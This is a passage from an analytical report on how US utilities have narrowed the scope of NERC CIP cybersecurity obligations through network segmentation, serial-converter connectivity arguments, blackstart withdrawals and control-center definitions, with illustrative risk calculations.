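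NERC's reading of the text is hard to fault, and it makes audits easier because nobody has to decide which systems an attacker might hit together. But it also makes the impact rating depend more on how finely the utility chooses to divide its BES Cyber Systems. NERC repeated the standard's advice against drawing the boundaries too tightly because this may create redundant paperwork. That advice will do little to deter an owner who can avoid medium-impact obligations by drawing tight boundaries.

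An owner can fairly rate the plant's systems low impact only if an intruder would have to break into each one separately. Suppose an owner leaves four controllers on one open network and declares each a separate system. If an intruder in one controller can send commands to the other three, each controller could affect 2,000 MW and should be rated medium impact.

### One attack on identical units

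Even if the units' systems are genuinely separate, an attacker who finds a way into one may be able to use it on the others. The units at one plant may use the same model of controller, with the same software flaws, and the same technicians may maintain them using the same passwords and laptops.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that the control system for each unit has a probability of 0.1 of being compromised over some period, and that the owner has given each of the four 500 MW units its own system. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from attack data. The grid loses at least 1,500 MW if three or four units go down. If the compromises are independent, the probability is:

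4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.0036 + 0.0001 = 0.0037

If the four systems are always compromised together by a single cause, the probability is 0.1, which is 27 times higher. The next table compares three ways of arranging the controls, again assuming a probability of 0.1 for each system.

| Arrangement | Independent compromises | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One system for all four units | 0.1 | 0.1 |
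| Two systems, two units each | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Four systems, one unit each | 0.0037 | 0.1 |

Segmentation reduces the risk of a large loss by a factor of 10 or 27 if compromises are independent, but not at all if they share one common cause. The segmented plant receives a low impact rating under criterion 2.1 in both cases.

Real plants lie somewhere in between. Suppose a common cause has a probability of 0.01 and separate causes account for the rest, so that each unit's total risk is still 0.1. The probability of losing at least three units is then about 0.013, more than three times what it would be under full independence, even though the common cause accounts for only about a tenth of each unit's risk. An owner who wants the benefit of segmentation therefore has to separate more than the networks. Different passwords, dedicated laptops for each unit and staggered software updates would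 make it harder for one attack to spread.

CIP-002 does not make these measures a condition of the low rating, and the rating removes some of the requirements that would help most. Although the owner has made it harder for a single failure to spread, it no longer has to perform patch checks or vulnerability assessments, both of which can find a flaw that all four units share.

This also weakens the comparison with fenced-off plants. Units that share a site are more likely to share staff and equipment than plants at different sites, so one attack is more likely to reach them all. But separate plants can also share a supplier, and coordinated attacks across many sites are a problem for the whole low-impact tier.

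Segmentation thus reduces risk when it blocks attacks that would otherwise disable several units, and Alrich was right to call it good practice for both security and reliability. But it becomes scope gaming, meaning a cut in obligations without a comparable cut in risk, if the owner separates identical systems just enough to satisfy the 1,500 MW test and then stops maintaining their security. Network diagrams are not enough to tell the two cases apart, because they show connections but not shared passwords or software flaws.

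### The attempt to extend segmentation to criterion 2.6

Owners have also tried to limit scope under criterion 2.6, which has no size threshold and covers facilities that a Reliability Coordinator or planner designates. The designation depends on Interconnection Reliability Operating Limits, which restrict flows, voltages or similar quantities to prevent instability or cascading blackouts over a wide area.

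The dispute began in December 2014, according to Alrich (2015), when the regional grid operator ISO New England emailed several generating companies to say that some of their equipment met the criterion. It named the automatic voltage regulator, which controls a generator's voltage, and the power system stabilizer, which damps oscillations. To calculate its operating limits, ISO New England needed to know whether these devices were working.

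Alrich (2015), in *Making it up as they Go along, Part I*, reports that three companies asked him whether the whole plant, one unit or only the voltage regulator had become medium impact. He discussed the question at an industry meeting with one of the companies and a senior NERC official. The official first said that the plant or unit was medium impact. This horrified the company's employees, since it could have added $1 million or more to their compliance costs, and the official then agreed that only the voltage regulator was medium impact.

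ISO New England then sent a second email after talking to the Northeast Power Coordinating Council (NPCC), the Regional Entity for New England. NPCC expected companies to protect only the main equipment that sent the status of the voltage regulator and stabilizer to the grid operator.

The technical case for this is good. If an attacker falsifies the status signal, ISO New England may calculate too generous a limit and run the grid closer to failure than it realizes. Protecting the signal addresses that danger directly, and medium-level security for every other system in the plant might add little.

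However, criterion 2.6 refers to "generation at a single plant location". When Alrich reread it after the meeting, he concluded that the NERC official had been right the first time, and that the wording covered the whole plant or at least a whole unit. He still thought the narrow outcome made practical sense, but he complained that NERC and the regions were settling the scope of a mandatory standard through emails and conversations, with little attention to its text.

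In April 2025, Gerry Adamski of Cogentrix, a company that manages power plants, asked NERC to change the criterion. According to *CIP-002-x Attachment 1* (Adamski, 2025), NPCC had advised companies that if they isolated the named systems, the rest of the plant would probably avoid the medium rating. Some companies isolated them, but NPCC's more recent guidance no longer recommends this approach. Adamski called the result "all or nothing" because one critical signal can now bring every BES Cyber System at the plant into the medium rating.

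He proposed adding a sentence that would limit the medium-impact category to systems tied to the specific functions the Reliability Coordinator or planner had named, and any subsystems they depended on. A matching change to another standard, FAC-014, would let the coordinator or planner name particular systems instead of whole plants. If they named none, the whole plant would remain in scope.

Adamski's cost argument is plausible but has little support. He estimated that protecting the whole plant costs at least five times as much per year as protecting the targeted systems, raising the total from several hundred thousand dollars to over $1 million. He also argued that companies had used segmentation for eight years without harming reliability, but this is weak evidence about security because the segmentation may never have faced a serious attack.

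Adamski also relied on utilities' freedom under CIP-002 to group their systems as they like, but that freedom alone does not lower a rating. Criterion 2.1 allows segmentation because it expressly limits which systems count. Criterion 2.6 has no such limit, which is why he needed a new sentence.

His proposal has one safeguard that criterion 2.1 lacks. The Reliability Coordinator or planner, which does not pay for the plant's compliance, would decide which functions are critical. The owner would still identify the supporting subsystems, and could leave some out, but would start from someone else's list of critical functions.

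NERC's Standards Committee had the request on its agenda for July 16, 2025. *Agenda Standards Committee Meeting* (2025) shows that NERC's CIP-002 project already had other proposals concerning the same criterion. One would revise the wording about what is critical to an operating limit. Another would expand scope by making a transmission operator's control center high impact if it serves a substation that meets criterion 2.6. NERC's board adopted CIP-002-8 in December 2024, four months before Adamski wrote, so a New England plant that isolated its voltage regulators on NPCC's earlier advice cannot count on the new version to restore that treatment.

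## How has network connectivity been used to stay out of scope?

Besides segmenting control systems so that each can affect less generation, a utility can reduce its obligations by changing how outsiders reach a system. Until 2016, devices in substations and power plants were exempt from the CIP standards if they had no routable or dial-up connection. They are now in scope, but a medium-impact system without External Routable Connectivity is still exempt from many of the requirements for its tier.

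Cutting a remote connection can make a system much harder to attack, but it also makes the system harder for utilities to monitor and maintain. The main dispute has been over systems that people can still reach remotely through a converter.

### Routable and serial links

A routable protocol, such as the internet's IP, gives each message a destination address that routers use to forward it from one network to another. Two devices can therefore communicate across hundreds of miles without a dedicated cable between them. A control center can use one IP network to reach all its substations, and an intruder who gets onto that network may be able to reach them too.

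A serial link carries data one bit at a time between devices attached to the same line. A message may contain a number that identifies one device on the line, but it has no address that a router could use to send it elsewhere. Many relays that protect power lines communicate this way, using protocols such as Modbus. To command one of these relays, an attacker has to connect to the serial line or take over a device attached to it.

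Basic Modbus cannot check who sent a command, so a relay's main protection is that its line is hard to reach. Connecting the other end of the line to an IP network can remove that protection.

### The exemption in the early versions

Under versions 1 to 4, a device that a critical asset depended on could become a critical cyber asset only if it met one of three conditions:

- it used a routable protocol to communicate outside its Electronic Security Perimeter
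- it used a routable protocol within a control center
- it accepted dial-up connections

A power plant whose controls had only serial links to the outside could therefore be a critical asset and still have no critical cyber assets. The exemption made some sense, since outsiders cannot easily attack a device they cannot reach. But it removed the duty to protect that device from someone who walked into the building with a laptop.

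Steven Parker, president of EnergySec, wrote in Power Magazine's *Introduction to NERC CIP Version 5* that even at plants that counted as critical, a wide range of equipment had stayed out of the rules "simply by avoiding the use of routable communication protocols". Many plants had virtually no CIP obligations. Parker had spent eight years at the utility PacifiCorp and helped set up the CIP audit program at the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), the Regional Entity for the western grid.

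However, he gives no figures or examples, and "avoiding" could mean removing an IP link or never installing one. NERC's survey totals don't settle this either, because they don't show how many of the blackstart resources without critical cyber assets had lost a routable connection.

Version 5 ended the exemption. Alrich (2014) explains in *Roll Your Own, Part V* that the definition of a BES Cyber Asset does not mention connections, so a serial relay can qualify. But many medium-impact requirements depend on External Routable Connectivity, so a utility's incentive shifted from proving that a device was not routable to proving that nobody outside could reach it by a routable path.

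### A serial relay behind an IP link

Suppose a control center sends messages over IP to an intermediate device at a substation, and a serial cable connects that device to a protective relay that has no IP connection of its own. Utilities disagreed about whether the relay had External Routable Connectivity. Alrich ran workshops at two transmission companies in late 2014, and this question was among the top two concerns at both.

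The answer depends largely on what the intermediate device does. If it is a terminal server that only converts messages, an intruder on the control center's network could attack the relay as follows:

1. The intruder puts a relay command inside an IP message and sends it to the terminal server's address.
2. The terminal server removes the IP addressing and sends the command down the serial cable.
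3. The relay carries out the command and replies.
4. The terminal server puts the reply in an IP message and returns it to the intruder.

The relay receives the same command as it would from a laptop plugged into its serial port. Conversion does not block the command, so the serial cable gives no protection against this attack.

A remote terminal unit, which collects readings at a substation, may instead ask the relay for data at regular intervals and pass the results to the control center without forwarding any messages in the other direction. One of Alrich's customers had this setup and argued that its relays lacked External Routable Connectivity because nobody outside could communicate with them. Alrich agreed, giving up an interpretation he had held for four years.

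The next day, a security professional at a large utility sent Alrich a counterexample, which he published in *Follow-Up to Last Week's Serial Post (not Post Cereal)* (2014) without naming the writer or the device model. If a utility did not properly configure that model of intermediate device, a remote user could log in through it to any attached relay and reprogram the relay. An auditor therefore has to check the device's settings and cannot rely on the type of device shown in a diagram.

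Alrich briefly considered treating a relay as connected whenever someone could hack through to it. Parker called the idea nonsensical, and Alrich dropped it in *Wrapping Up Serial* (2014). It would have been hard to apply, since a relay's status could change each time someone found a software flaw. A known setting that lets remote users send commands to the relay doesn't pose this problem, because the utility can check for it and turn it off.

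### What NERC and its regions said

The uncertainty predated version 5. Under NERC's 2010 guidance on critical cyber assets, a serial device could qualify if it used a routable connection to communicate outside its perimeter, but utilities disagreed about which devices did so. During a webinar in December 2014, a member of the team drafting the next revision suggested another test based on whether someone outside the site could address the device directly.

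Alrich (2015), in *ERC*, understood an April 2015 NERC memorandum to mean that converting a message from IP to serial does not end External Routable Connectivity. At least one Regional Entity read the memorandum more strictly and held that a relay had such connectivity if any part of the path from the control center was routable.

Morgan King, an auditor at WECC, had taken a narrower view that January. He distinguished a device that only converts messages from one that ends the incoming IP session and starts a separate serial session with the relay. King considered the connectivity broken if users had to log in to the intermediate device before they could connect to the relay. Another auditor later told Alrich that a login was not enough, and that the device also had to reformulate the user's commands and act as a proxy, dealing with the relay on the user's behalf.

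The table shows how these readings apply to the same relay.

| Reading | Device only converts | Device also requires a login |
|---|---|---|
| Any routable link on the path counts | Has connectivity | Has connectivity |
| King: a new session after a login breaks it | Has connectivity | No connectivity |
| Second auditor: the device must also reformulate commands and act as a proxy | Has connectivity | Has connectivity |

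All three agree about simple conversion, so a utility that relies on a converter alone has little support. They disagree about the login, so a utility could get a different answer in another region or from another auditor.

King's reading has a practical weakness. A login makes the relay harder to attack, but an intruder with a stolen password can get past the login. If one password were enough to end the connectivity, a utility that added this weak control would not need stronger ones such as multi-factor login, at least where the intermediate device was not itself a BES Cyber System. The strict reading avoids this, but it also covers a relay that an outsider cannot command at all.

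NERC did not settle the matter. It withdrew its April memoranda in July 2015, as Alrich (2015) later recalled, and its staff were not supposed to interpret the standards outside the formal process. Utilities had to interpret the standards themselves and document their reasoning for auditors as the version 5 compliance deadline approached.

### How the low-impact rules changed

FERC intervened through the rules for low-impact systems. NERC had proposed a separate term for these systems, Low Impact External Routable Connectivity, and its guidance included a diagram in which a login and a new connection ended this connectivity. King had cited the same diagram to support his view. In July 2015, FERC objected to the idea that a "protocol break", where communication changes from routable to serial, would be enough to end this connectivity. According to Alrich (2015), FERC left open whether something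 else might be enough.

In January 2016, FERC's Order No. 822 required NERC to clarify the word "direct" in the low-impact definition. Alrich thought FERC was responding to the earlier argument about medium-impact relays, because utilities were not yet using the low-impact term.

NERC then dropped the term and wrote the idea into the requirement itself, in CIP-003-7. One diagram for that version shows IP traffic entering a low-impact site and passing through a converter to a serial system. The system still has external connectivity, as Alrich describes it, but the utility can comply by having the intermediate device control access.

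This approach is better than the one in King's test because it treats the login as protection for a connected system, so adding a login satisfies a requirement instead of removing the requirement. But NERC applied this approach only to the low-impact rules and left the definition for medium-impact systems unchanged. By 2017, Alrich had decided that the definition was a "black hole", and he recommended replacing it with a list of cases that did or did not count.

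Some other requirements depend less on the wording. ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Supply Chain Cyber Security Requirements in Depth Part 2* (2019) advised that the supply-chain security rules covered all data communications into or out of the relevant perimeters, including dial-up and leased serial lines. An auditor could treat either as remote access, so a utility would gain nothing by replacing an IP link with a leased serial line.

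### Which revisions has FERC approved?

In March 2026, FERC approved 18 revised definitions in Order No. 919, *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), including those of External Routable Connectivity and Interactive Remote Access (remote sessions by human users). In the same order, FERC approved CIP-005-8, which contains the requirements for network perimeters and remote access.

NERC revised the standards so that utilities could run several virtual machines on one physical computer. It also adjusted language that assumed every utility would protect its systems with a perimeter. A rule based on physical computers and cables is hard to apply to virtual machines because an administrator can move them or change their connections in software.

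The order does not settle the argument over serial converters. It neither reproduces the new definitions nor discusses the relay case, and most of the seven parties that commented on the proposal didn't mention the definitions. FERC approved them because they would give everyone a consistent understanding of the terms. How a relay behind a converter is treated will depend on the new wording and on how auditors apply it. Utilities may adopt the standards early, at six, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect in May 2026, and those that don't can keep using the old definition until 2028.

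FERC was stricter about another way utilities could excuse themselves from requirements. NERC wanted to let a utility decide for itself that a device could not meet a requirement and choose its own substitute. FERC objected that regulators would learn of these exceptions only through audits, and it ordered NERC to set criteria, collect reports from utilities and publish totals in an annual filing. That order does not cover claims that a relay lacks External Routable Connectivity, even though such a claim can remove more requirements than one of these exceptions.

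### Have utilities disconnected equipment because of the rules?

The available reports suggest that the rules influenced utilities' decisions about connections, but they do not show how often. Parker's article is an industry specialist's remark about the old exemption. Alrich, a consultant, describes a customer that kept its IP link and argued that the relays behind it were not reachable. Neither describes a named utility that removed a working connection.

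Verve Industrial, which sells security software for industrial equipment, makes the most direct claim about the current rules. After FERC published lessons from its 2018 audits, Verve wrote that many utilities avoided some configuration control on serial devices. It said they feared that the communication path needed to update the settings would create External Routable Connectivity and increase their compliance risk. Verve works with utilities and may have seen this often, but it gave no number of cases and was promoting a product for the problem.

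In one of its lessons, FERC advised utilities to consider the remote configuration of devices through IP-to-serial bridges during vulnerability assessments. Verve took this as encouragement to manage the devices remotely. The advice could equally be a warning to check whether someone else could reconfigure them through the bridge.

Verve also described a common workaround in which an engineer opens a remote session on the terminal server and uses it to start a second session with the relay by hand. Verve suggested automating these steps so that a utility could retrieve and change settings "without extending your ERC boundaries".

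That may be useful for maintenance, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the relay is not remotely accessible. If authorized software can change a relay's settings from another site, an intruder who takes over that software can probably change them too. A utility that used this setup to avoid the requirements for connected systems would come close to scope gaming, because it would still have a working remote path to the relay.

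Academic research covers disconnection less. Rebecca Slayton and Aaron Clark-Ginsberg's *Beyond regulatory capture* (2018) uses the history of the CIP standards to challenge the usual account of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its private interests. It argues that making and debating rules helps create the expertise regulators rely on, so this expertise is not politically neutral. The converter dispute fits this description well, because engineers, consultants and auditors were working out what "connectivity" meant while utilities were already preparing to comply.

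In a second study, the same researchers examined how the standards had affected cybersecurity risks. CIRI's *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks* (2019), a summary of Clark-Ginsberg's March 2019 talk on the study, reports that the standards reduced many but not all risks and "at times may have worsened them". The summary does not identify which risks may have grown, so it does not show that removing connections made utilities less secure. Neither the summary nor the abstract of the 2018 paper gives a sample size.

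The motive for staying out of scope is easier to document. *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin et al., 2025) reports interviews with 22 US professionals who had implemented, audited or drafted the CIP standards. Seventeen said that utilities most often violated CIP-005, CIP-007 and CIP-010, which cover network perimeters, system security and configuration. Fourteen described a zero-tolerance approach in which a single missed item counts as a violation. One said CIP-010 was difficult partly because of the number of devices in scope.

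Each connected device gives a utility more chances to make a mistake, so keeping devices disconnected can be attractive even if the controls are cheap. But the interviews are evidence of this pressure, not of how utilities responded to it. Most participants had worked on the utility side, which may have made them more likely to emphasize the burden.

### What does disconnection do to security?

Removing a remote path takes away one of an attacker's biggest advantages. An intruder on a shared network might reach relays at dozens of substations in one night, which is the coordinated attack that worried Assante in 2009. An attacker without remote access would have to visit each site or compromise something that staff carry there. A utility that fully disconnects a relay whose settings rarely change probably gains more security than it loses.

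Disconnecting equipment has greater drawbacks when the equipment needs regular attention. Engineers cannot remotely compare a relay's settings with the approved version, so an error or a malicious change may stay in place until someone visits. The utility also has to send a technician to install a patch. Utilities must still check for patches and assess vulnerabilities on disconnected medium-impact systems, but the work takes longer and they may put off anything they can.

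When a utility cuts the connections to its medium-impact systems, the technicians who visit the site become the main way in for an attacker, yet the utility can stop running background checks on them. The rules still require controls on the laptops and removable drives that technicians use with those systems.

Connectivity also affects which systems must be monitored. CIP-015-1, the new standard on internal network traffic, covers high-impact systems even if they have no outside connection, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025). For low-impact sites, the new version of CIP-003 adds a requirement to detect malicious communications, which FERC describes as applying to sites with external routable connectivity.

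| System | With external routable connectivity | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| High impact | Monitor traffic inside the network (CIP-015-1) | Same |
| Medium impact | Monitor traffic inside the network (CIP-015-1) | No duty under CIP-015-1 |
| Low impact | Detect malicious communications to or between sites (CIP-003-11) | No such duty |

A relay with only a serial cable has no network traffic to monitor in this way, so exempting it reduces security very little. The exemption matters more at a medium-impact substation that has an internal IP network but no outside connection. If a technician's laptop infects one device there, the malware can spread to others over the local network, and CIP-015-1 does not require the utility to look for it.

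## Have utilities withdrawn assets or changed their roles to avoid a stricter rating?

Some CIP-002 criteria depend on what an asset does, such as restarting the grid after a blackout or controlling remote substations. An owner can also avoid the rating by giving up that role, without rewiring or disconnecting anything. The best evidence that owners might do this concerns blackstart resources.

### Why NERC lowered the rating of blackstart units

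After a blackout, a blackstart unit sends power along a chain of lines and switches, called a cranking path, to a plant that cannot start by itself. Under NERC's definition, a generator is a blackstart resource only if it is in the restoration plan of the Transmission Operator, the company that runs the local transmission system. A unit that leaves the plan is therefore no longer a blackstart resource, even if it can still start by itself.

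Version 4 of CIP-002 made every blackstart resource in a restoration plan a critical asset. The first draft of version 5, in November 2011, rated these resources medium impact, and the version NERC's board adopted a year later rated them low impact.

The drafters gave blackstart units and cranking paths a low rating because they decided it would do the least harm to restoration. They had heard that owners might withdraw the service to avoid higher compliance costs. NERC's Operating and Planning Committees told them informally that the number of blackstart resources had already fallen because of CIP costs, environmental rules and other risks, and warned that a much more expensive category could reduce it further. The drafters explained their reasons in guidance attached to the standard and reprinted in NERC's *Technical Rationale* for the latest revision.

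They also called the low rating a net gain for reliability. Many blackstart units had no obligations under the earlier versions, which covered only connected devices, and every unit would now need basic access controls and an incident response plan. But units that had to meet the full set of CIP requirements before could now need only these basic measures.

### What does the 25% figure show?

The guidance contains one number, a 25% reduction in blackstart resources "as a result of the Version 1 language", which one Reliability Coordinator reported. It does not name the coordinator or give the number of units, their capacity or the period covered.

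The wording attributes the reduction to the CIP standards, but the guidance offers no evidence for that attribution. Any of these events could have reduced the count:

- an owner closed an old plant that happened to provide blackstart service
- an owner kept the plant running but stopped offering the service
- a Transmission Operator removed a unit that its restoration plan no longer needed

Closing a plant for other reasons is not a response to the CIP standards. Even if compliance costs explain the other two, the effect on restoration depends on whether the unit could still help in an emergency.

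Another reason for caution is that, under version 1, an owner could often have avoided compliance costs without giving up blackstart service, either through the test it wrote itself to identify critical assets or through the exemption for unconnected devices. Some owners may still have preferred to withdraw, particularly if they expected auditors to challenge their methods or later versions to be stricter.

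The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many owners withdrew because of the rules. It is better evidence of why NERC lowered the rating, which the drafters did partly because they believed owners would leave. Owners who stayed also received the lower rating.

### Later evidence on the supply of blackstart units

In 2018, staff from FERC, NERC and the Regional Entities published a study of nine organizations with restoration duties that had volunteered to take part. Some had lost blackstart units over the previous decade, which they attributed to regulations and the retirement of aging, uneconomic plants. All nine had verified that they still had enough units for their restoration plans, and most had access to capable units outside those plans.

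This is reassuring about the nine participants, but the study team had looked for organizations it considered competent in the areas under study. Some participants had also adjusted their plans to fit the blackstart units available, for example by changing which customers they would reconnect first. One had so few suitable units that its plan bypassed major areas of demand. It had enough units to carry out that plan, but was trying to acquire more to restore a large metropolitan area sooner.

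Steven Naumann, a former vice president at the utility company Exelon, thinks there is too little evidence to say why units leave blackstart service. He writes in *Will There be Sufficient Blackstart Resources* that there is no clear record of how many have retired, where, or why, and he wants FERC to open an inquiry. Most of the public information he found came from legal disputes over payments for blackstart service, in which companies seeking higher payments have a reason to emphasize their risks.

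Naumann also asks why compliance costs would drive owners away if they could recover those costs in full. He suggests owners may worry more about penalties. The regional grid operator PJM told FERC in 2021 that blackstart owners faced "unique risks", including NERC audits and fines. Some of that risk comes from mandatory tests of blackstart units, so a low CIP rating would not remove that part. Consumer advocates had argued earlier that year that PJM's concerns about owners leaving were overblown.

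The low rating reduced the extra cost of offering the service. In 2018, ISO New England told FERC that the CIP requirements for blackstart units were now the same as for any other generator in the BES, and it removed certain CIP costs from its payments. An owner who withdraws a unit from blackstart service today would therefore usually save little on CIP compliance, unless the unit is in the BES only because of that service. This makes the CIP rating a less likely cause of any withdrawals since version 5 took effect.

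NERC's more recent *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) looked at whether the remaining units would work. During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, more than 150 designated blackstart units in the eastern United States, with a total capacity of about 19,000 MW, had outages or other failures. About 77% of them burned natural gas. A count of listed units, like the one behind the 25% figure, can therefore overstate how much help the grid would have after a blackout. The report makes nine new recommendations on subjects such as backup fuel, cold-weather procedures and testing, but none on cybersecurity.

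### Do blackstart units deserve more protection?

The argument for a stricter rating is that the grid needs blackstart units to recover from a blackout, so an attacker who causes one could prolong it by disabling them too. Blackstart equipment may also sit unused for long periods, so nobody may notice a compromise until the unit fails to start. Most participants in the 2018 study planned for at least two blackstart units in each island, a section of the grid that operators restore separately before reconnecting it to the rest. One participant had only one unit per island.

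NERC's treatment of automatic load shedding supports this argument. Load-shedding systems disconnect customers to stop a grid collapse, and they become medium impact at 300 MW, compared with 1,500 MW for power plants. The drafters justified the lower threshold by calling load shedding a "last ditch" effort to save the grid. Blackstart units are also a last resort, but NERC rated them low impact because it feared that their owners would withdraw them.

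Whether a stricter rating would help depends on how many owners would leave and how much safer the remaining units would become. In an illustrative example, an island has two blackstart units, and each has a 0.2 probability of being disabled by an attack under the low rating. A medium rating would halve that probability but might cause one owner to withdraw its unit. The table shows the probability that no unit works.

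| Rating and units | Independent attacks | One attack disables every unit |
|---|---|---|
| Low, two units | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Medium, two units | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Medium, one unit | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If attacks are independent, the harm from losing a unit outweighs the benefit of better security, but if one attack would disable both units, the stricter rating helps even after one owner withdraws. NERC's guidance estimates neither the number of withdrawals nor the security benefit, so it cannot show that the low rating was the better choice.

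NERC could also have written a separate set of requirements for blackstart units. Requiring a list of devices, a protected network boundary and logs of outside connections would have addressed some of the risk at a lower cost than the full medium tier. Grid operators could have paid for this work through their blackstart rates.

### MISO's warning about must-run plants

Version 4 raised a similar problem for plants often called must-run, which planners consider necessary to prevent serious reliability problems over the long term. Such a plant became a critical asset once a planner had designated it and told its owner. MISO, a regional grid operator, warned that owners might take these plants out of service before planners could designate them.

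FERC disagreed in Order No. 761, arguing that owners could recover their costs. It said it would consider requests to change rates, and noted that it had conditionally approved PJM's plan to pay blackstart providers for the cost of CIP compliance. MISO could also use contracts called System Support Agreements to pay must-run plants to stay open.

This is a good answer for an owner who objects only to the expense, but it is less convincing for one who fears penalties or must decide whether to close a plant before knowing what FERC will allow it to recover. FERC's example also fits poorly with NERC's decision seven months later. PJM's arrangement was for blackstart units, yet NERC's board adopted the low rating for those units because owners might leave over compliance costs.

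NERC kept must-run plants in the medium tier but limited the effect by excluding plants that planners need only for short-term emergencies, and generally those that support only local voltage. In describing MISO's warning, FERC mentions no plant that had closed to avoid designation, so the warning is evidence of a possible incentive rather than of withdrawals.

MISO and other grid operators also wanted owners to have a way to challenge a planner's decision. FERC refused because planners make these decisions under other reliability standards, for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity. This makes it harder for owners to avoid the rating by disputing it, but may give an owner who disagrees more reason to retire the plant.

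### When does a transmission owner have a control center?

Transmission companies can avoid a stricter rating by describing their role differently. Under CIP-002-5.1a, a transmission control center's rating depends on which assets it controls and whether it performs the functions of a Transmission Operator. The current definition of a Control Center lists Transmission Operators but not transmission owners, even though some owners can open and close breakers at many substations.

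In a field test for the new standard, NERC found that some of these owners thought they had no Control Center because they lacked the authority to operate the grid. NERC's *Response to Comments* (2024) calls this incorrect. An attacker who takes over the owner's control system can operate the breakers without anyone's authority.

An owner that made this mistake could still be subject to the CIP standards. Under NERC's older guidance, a system outside a Control Center is still medium impact if it operates a facility that meets a medium criterion. For example, an owner that controlled a 500 kV substation might have rated its control system medium when it should have been high.

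CIP-002-8 adds a separate definition of Control Center for transmission owners. An owner has a Control Center if its supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which monitors and operates distant equipment, can operate transmission facilities at more than one location in real time. The definition applies whether or not the owner has operators at the site.

Some companies objected that this was stricter than the definition for Transmission Operators, which refers to facilities with operating staff. NERC replied that the SCADA system needs protection wherever the operators work, since another company might use it remotely. NERC also rejected a suggestion to replace "capability" with "authority", a change that would have let owners repeat the original mistake.

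The requirement for two locations can still exclude some owners. In a rationale for an earlier draft, NERC gave the example of a company that controls the breakers at both ends of a single line. The company has no Control Center because it controls only one transmission facility, although at two locations. A company that controls two lines from breakers at one substation has no Control Center either, because everything it controls is at one location. It would have one if it also controlled a breaker on one of the lines at another substation.

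The reference to SCADA leaves another possible gap because, as commenters warned, companies can also control equipment through terminal servers and other remote-access tools. NERC deliberately chose the narrower wording to avoid covering offices where engineers change relay settings, even though those engineers may be able to operate a breaker remotely. NERC said other CIP categories might still cover such equipment. An owner that moved routine control from SCADA to remote-access tools could argue that it no longer had a Control Center, but NERC would have a strong counterargument if the owner still ran the grid from the same facility in the normal course of business.

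### Which control centers move up or down?

The new definition can raise the impact rating of some transmission owners' systems, while the new criterion 2.12 can lower the rating of small Transmission Operators' control centers. The table covers companies that can control several substations through SCADA and don't use the exclusion for local networks. Except in the first row, none of the assets a company controls would make its control center high impact.

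| Company | Its rating under CIP-002-5.1a | Rating under CIP-002-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner that claimed no Control Center, controls a 500 kV substation | Medium | High |
| Owner that claimed no Control Center, 8,000 points | Low | Medium |
| Owner that claimed no Control Center, 4,000 points | Low | Low |
| Transmission Operator, 8,000 points | Medium | Medium |
| Transmission Operator, 4,000 points | Medium | Low |

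NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024) gives companies more time to comply when their systems move to a higher category. In its approval order, FERC does not estimate how many centers will move to a higher or lower category.

NERC set the 6,000-point threshold by doubling the 3,000 points a substation must exceed to be medium impact, because a Control Center must cover at least two locations. The field test included totals from 500 to 11,300 points and found no reliability risk for any participant. On that evidence alone, NERC could have chosen a much higher threshold.

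The test also left out an important risk, that an attacker could use a small center's network to reach a larger one. As FERC describes it, NERC examined the participants under different power-flow scenarios, which can show what happens to the grid if an attacker misuses the lines a center controls but cannot detect this risk. The Regional Entity for the Southwest Power Pool had raised it in comments on version 4, and FERC agreed in 2012 that the standards should take such connections into account. NERC said at the time that version 5 would give every control center medium or high protection. CIP-002-8 lowers the rating of some small centers without counting their connections to others.

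### Can a company divide control to stay below the threshold?

Criterion 2.12 adds up the lines for each control center, not for the whole company. If a company runs forty 138 kV lines from one center, that center scores 10,000 points and is medium impact unless the exclusion for local networks lowers its score to 6,000 or less. If the company ran twenty of the lines from each of two centers, both would score 5,000 and be low impact.

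The split would not help if operators at either center could still control all forty lines, perhaps because each center served as the other's backup. Both centers would then score 10,000. Two separate SCADA systems would also require extra staff and equipment, which could cost more than complying at the medium level.

NERC limits the exclusion to one group of connected lines because it did not want companies to "segment off multiple areas". The company still chooses the boundary, and that choice can decide the rating. In one of NERC's examples, excluding fourteen 138 kV lines lowers a center's total from 9,400 points to 5,900, just below the threshold. If one of the remaining lines ran at 345 kV instead of 230 kV, the total would fall only to 6,500 and the center would stay medium.

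A company that uses the exclusion must measure the power leaving the group and show that it stays within the limit. NERC counts gross exports, so power flowing into the group at one point does not offset power leaving at another. This makes it hard to hide an important transmission route or a large generator inside a supposedly local network.

The way NERC counts lines creates another incentive, this time against installing breakers. A line generally runs between the breakers that isolate it during a fault. A 230 kV line that supplies two substations along its route counts as one line, worth 700 points, if neither substation has breakers on it. If the utility installed breakers at both, the line would become three lines worth 2,100 points. The breakers could improve reliability by confining a fault to a shorter section, but they could also push the control center into the medium tier.

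Neither NERC's rationale nor FERC's order identifies a company that has divided control or avoided installing breakers to stay below a threshold. CIP-002-8 is not yet enforceable, so companies have had little reason to arrange their control centers around the 6,000-point test. Under the current standard, dividing a Transmission Operator's control center would not bring either half below a medium rating.

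## What risk remains in the low-impact tier?

When a utility reduces its scope, the affected systems usually move to the low-impact tier, where few requirements apply. The remaining risk depends on how well utilities protect these systems and what an attacker could do with many low-impact sites at once. NERC considers a single low-impact site a minor danger to the wider grid, but it has concluded that a coordinated attack on many of them could do as much harm as an attack on a medium- or high-impact system.

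### How much of the grid is low impact?

NERC counted low-impact sites in a mandatory survey of US utilities in late 2019. NERC's *Supply Chain Risk Assessment* (2019) reports that 654 of the 1,040 utilities that responded, or 63%, had only low-impact systems. About 87% of all locations had low-impact systems.

The 87% is a share of locations, not of generating capacity or devices. A substation with both medium- and low-impact systems appeared in both counts. An owner who had segmented a four-unit plant counted it as four low-impact locations, which made the tier look larger. Utilities could also give approximate numbers.

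NERC estimated in 2011 that plants of 1,500 MW or more had 29% of US generating capacity. If that share still holds, about 71% of capacity is at smaller plants, which are low impact unless another criterion applies.

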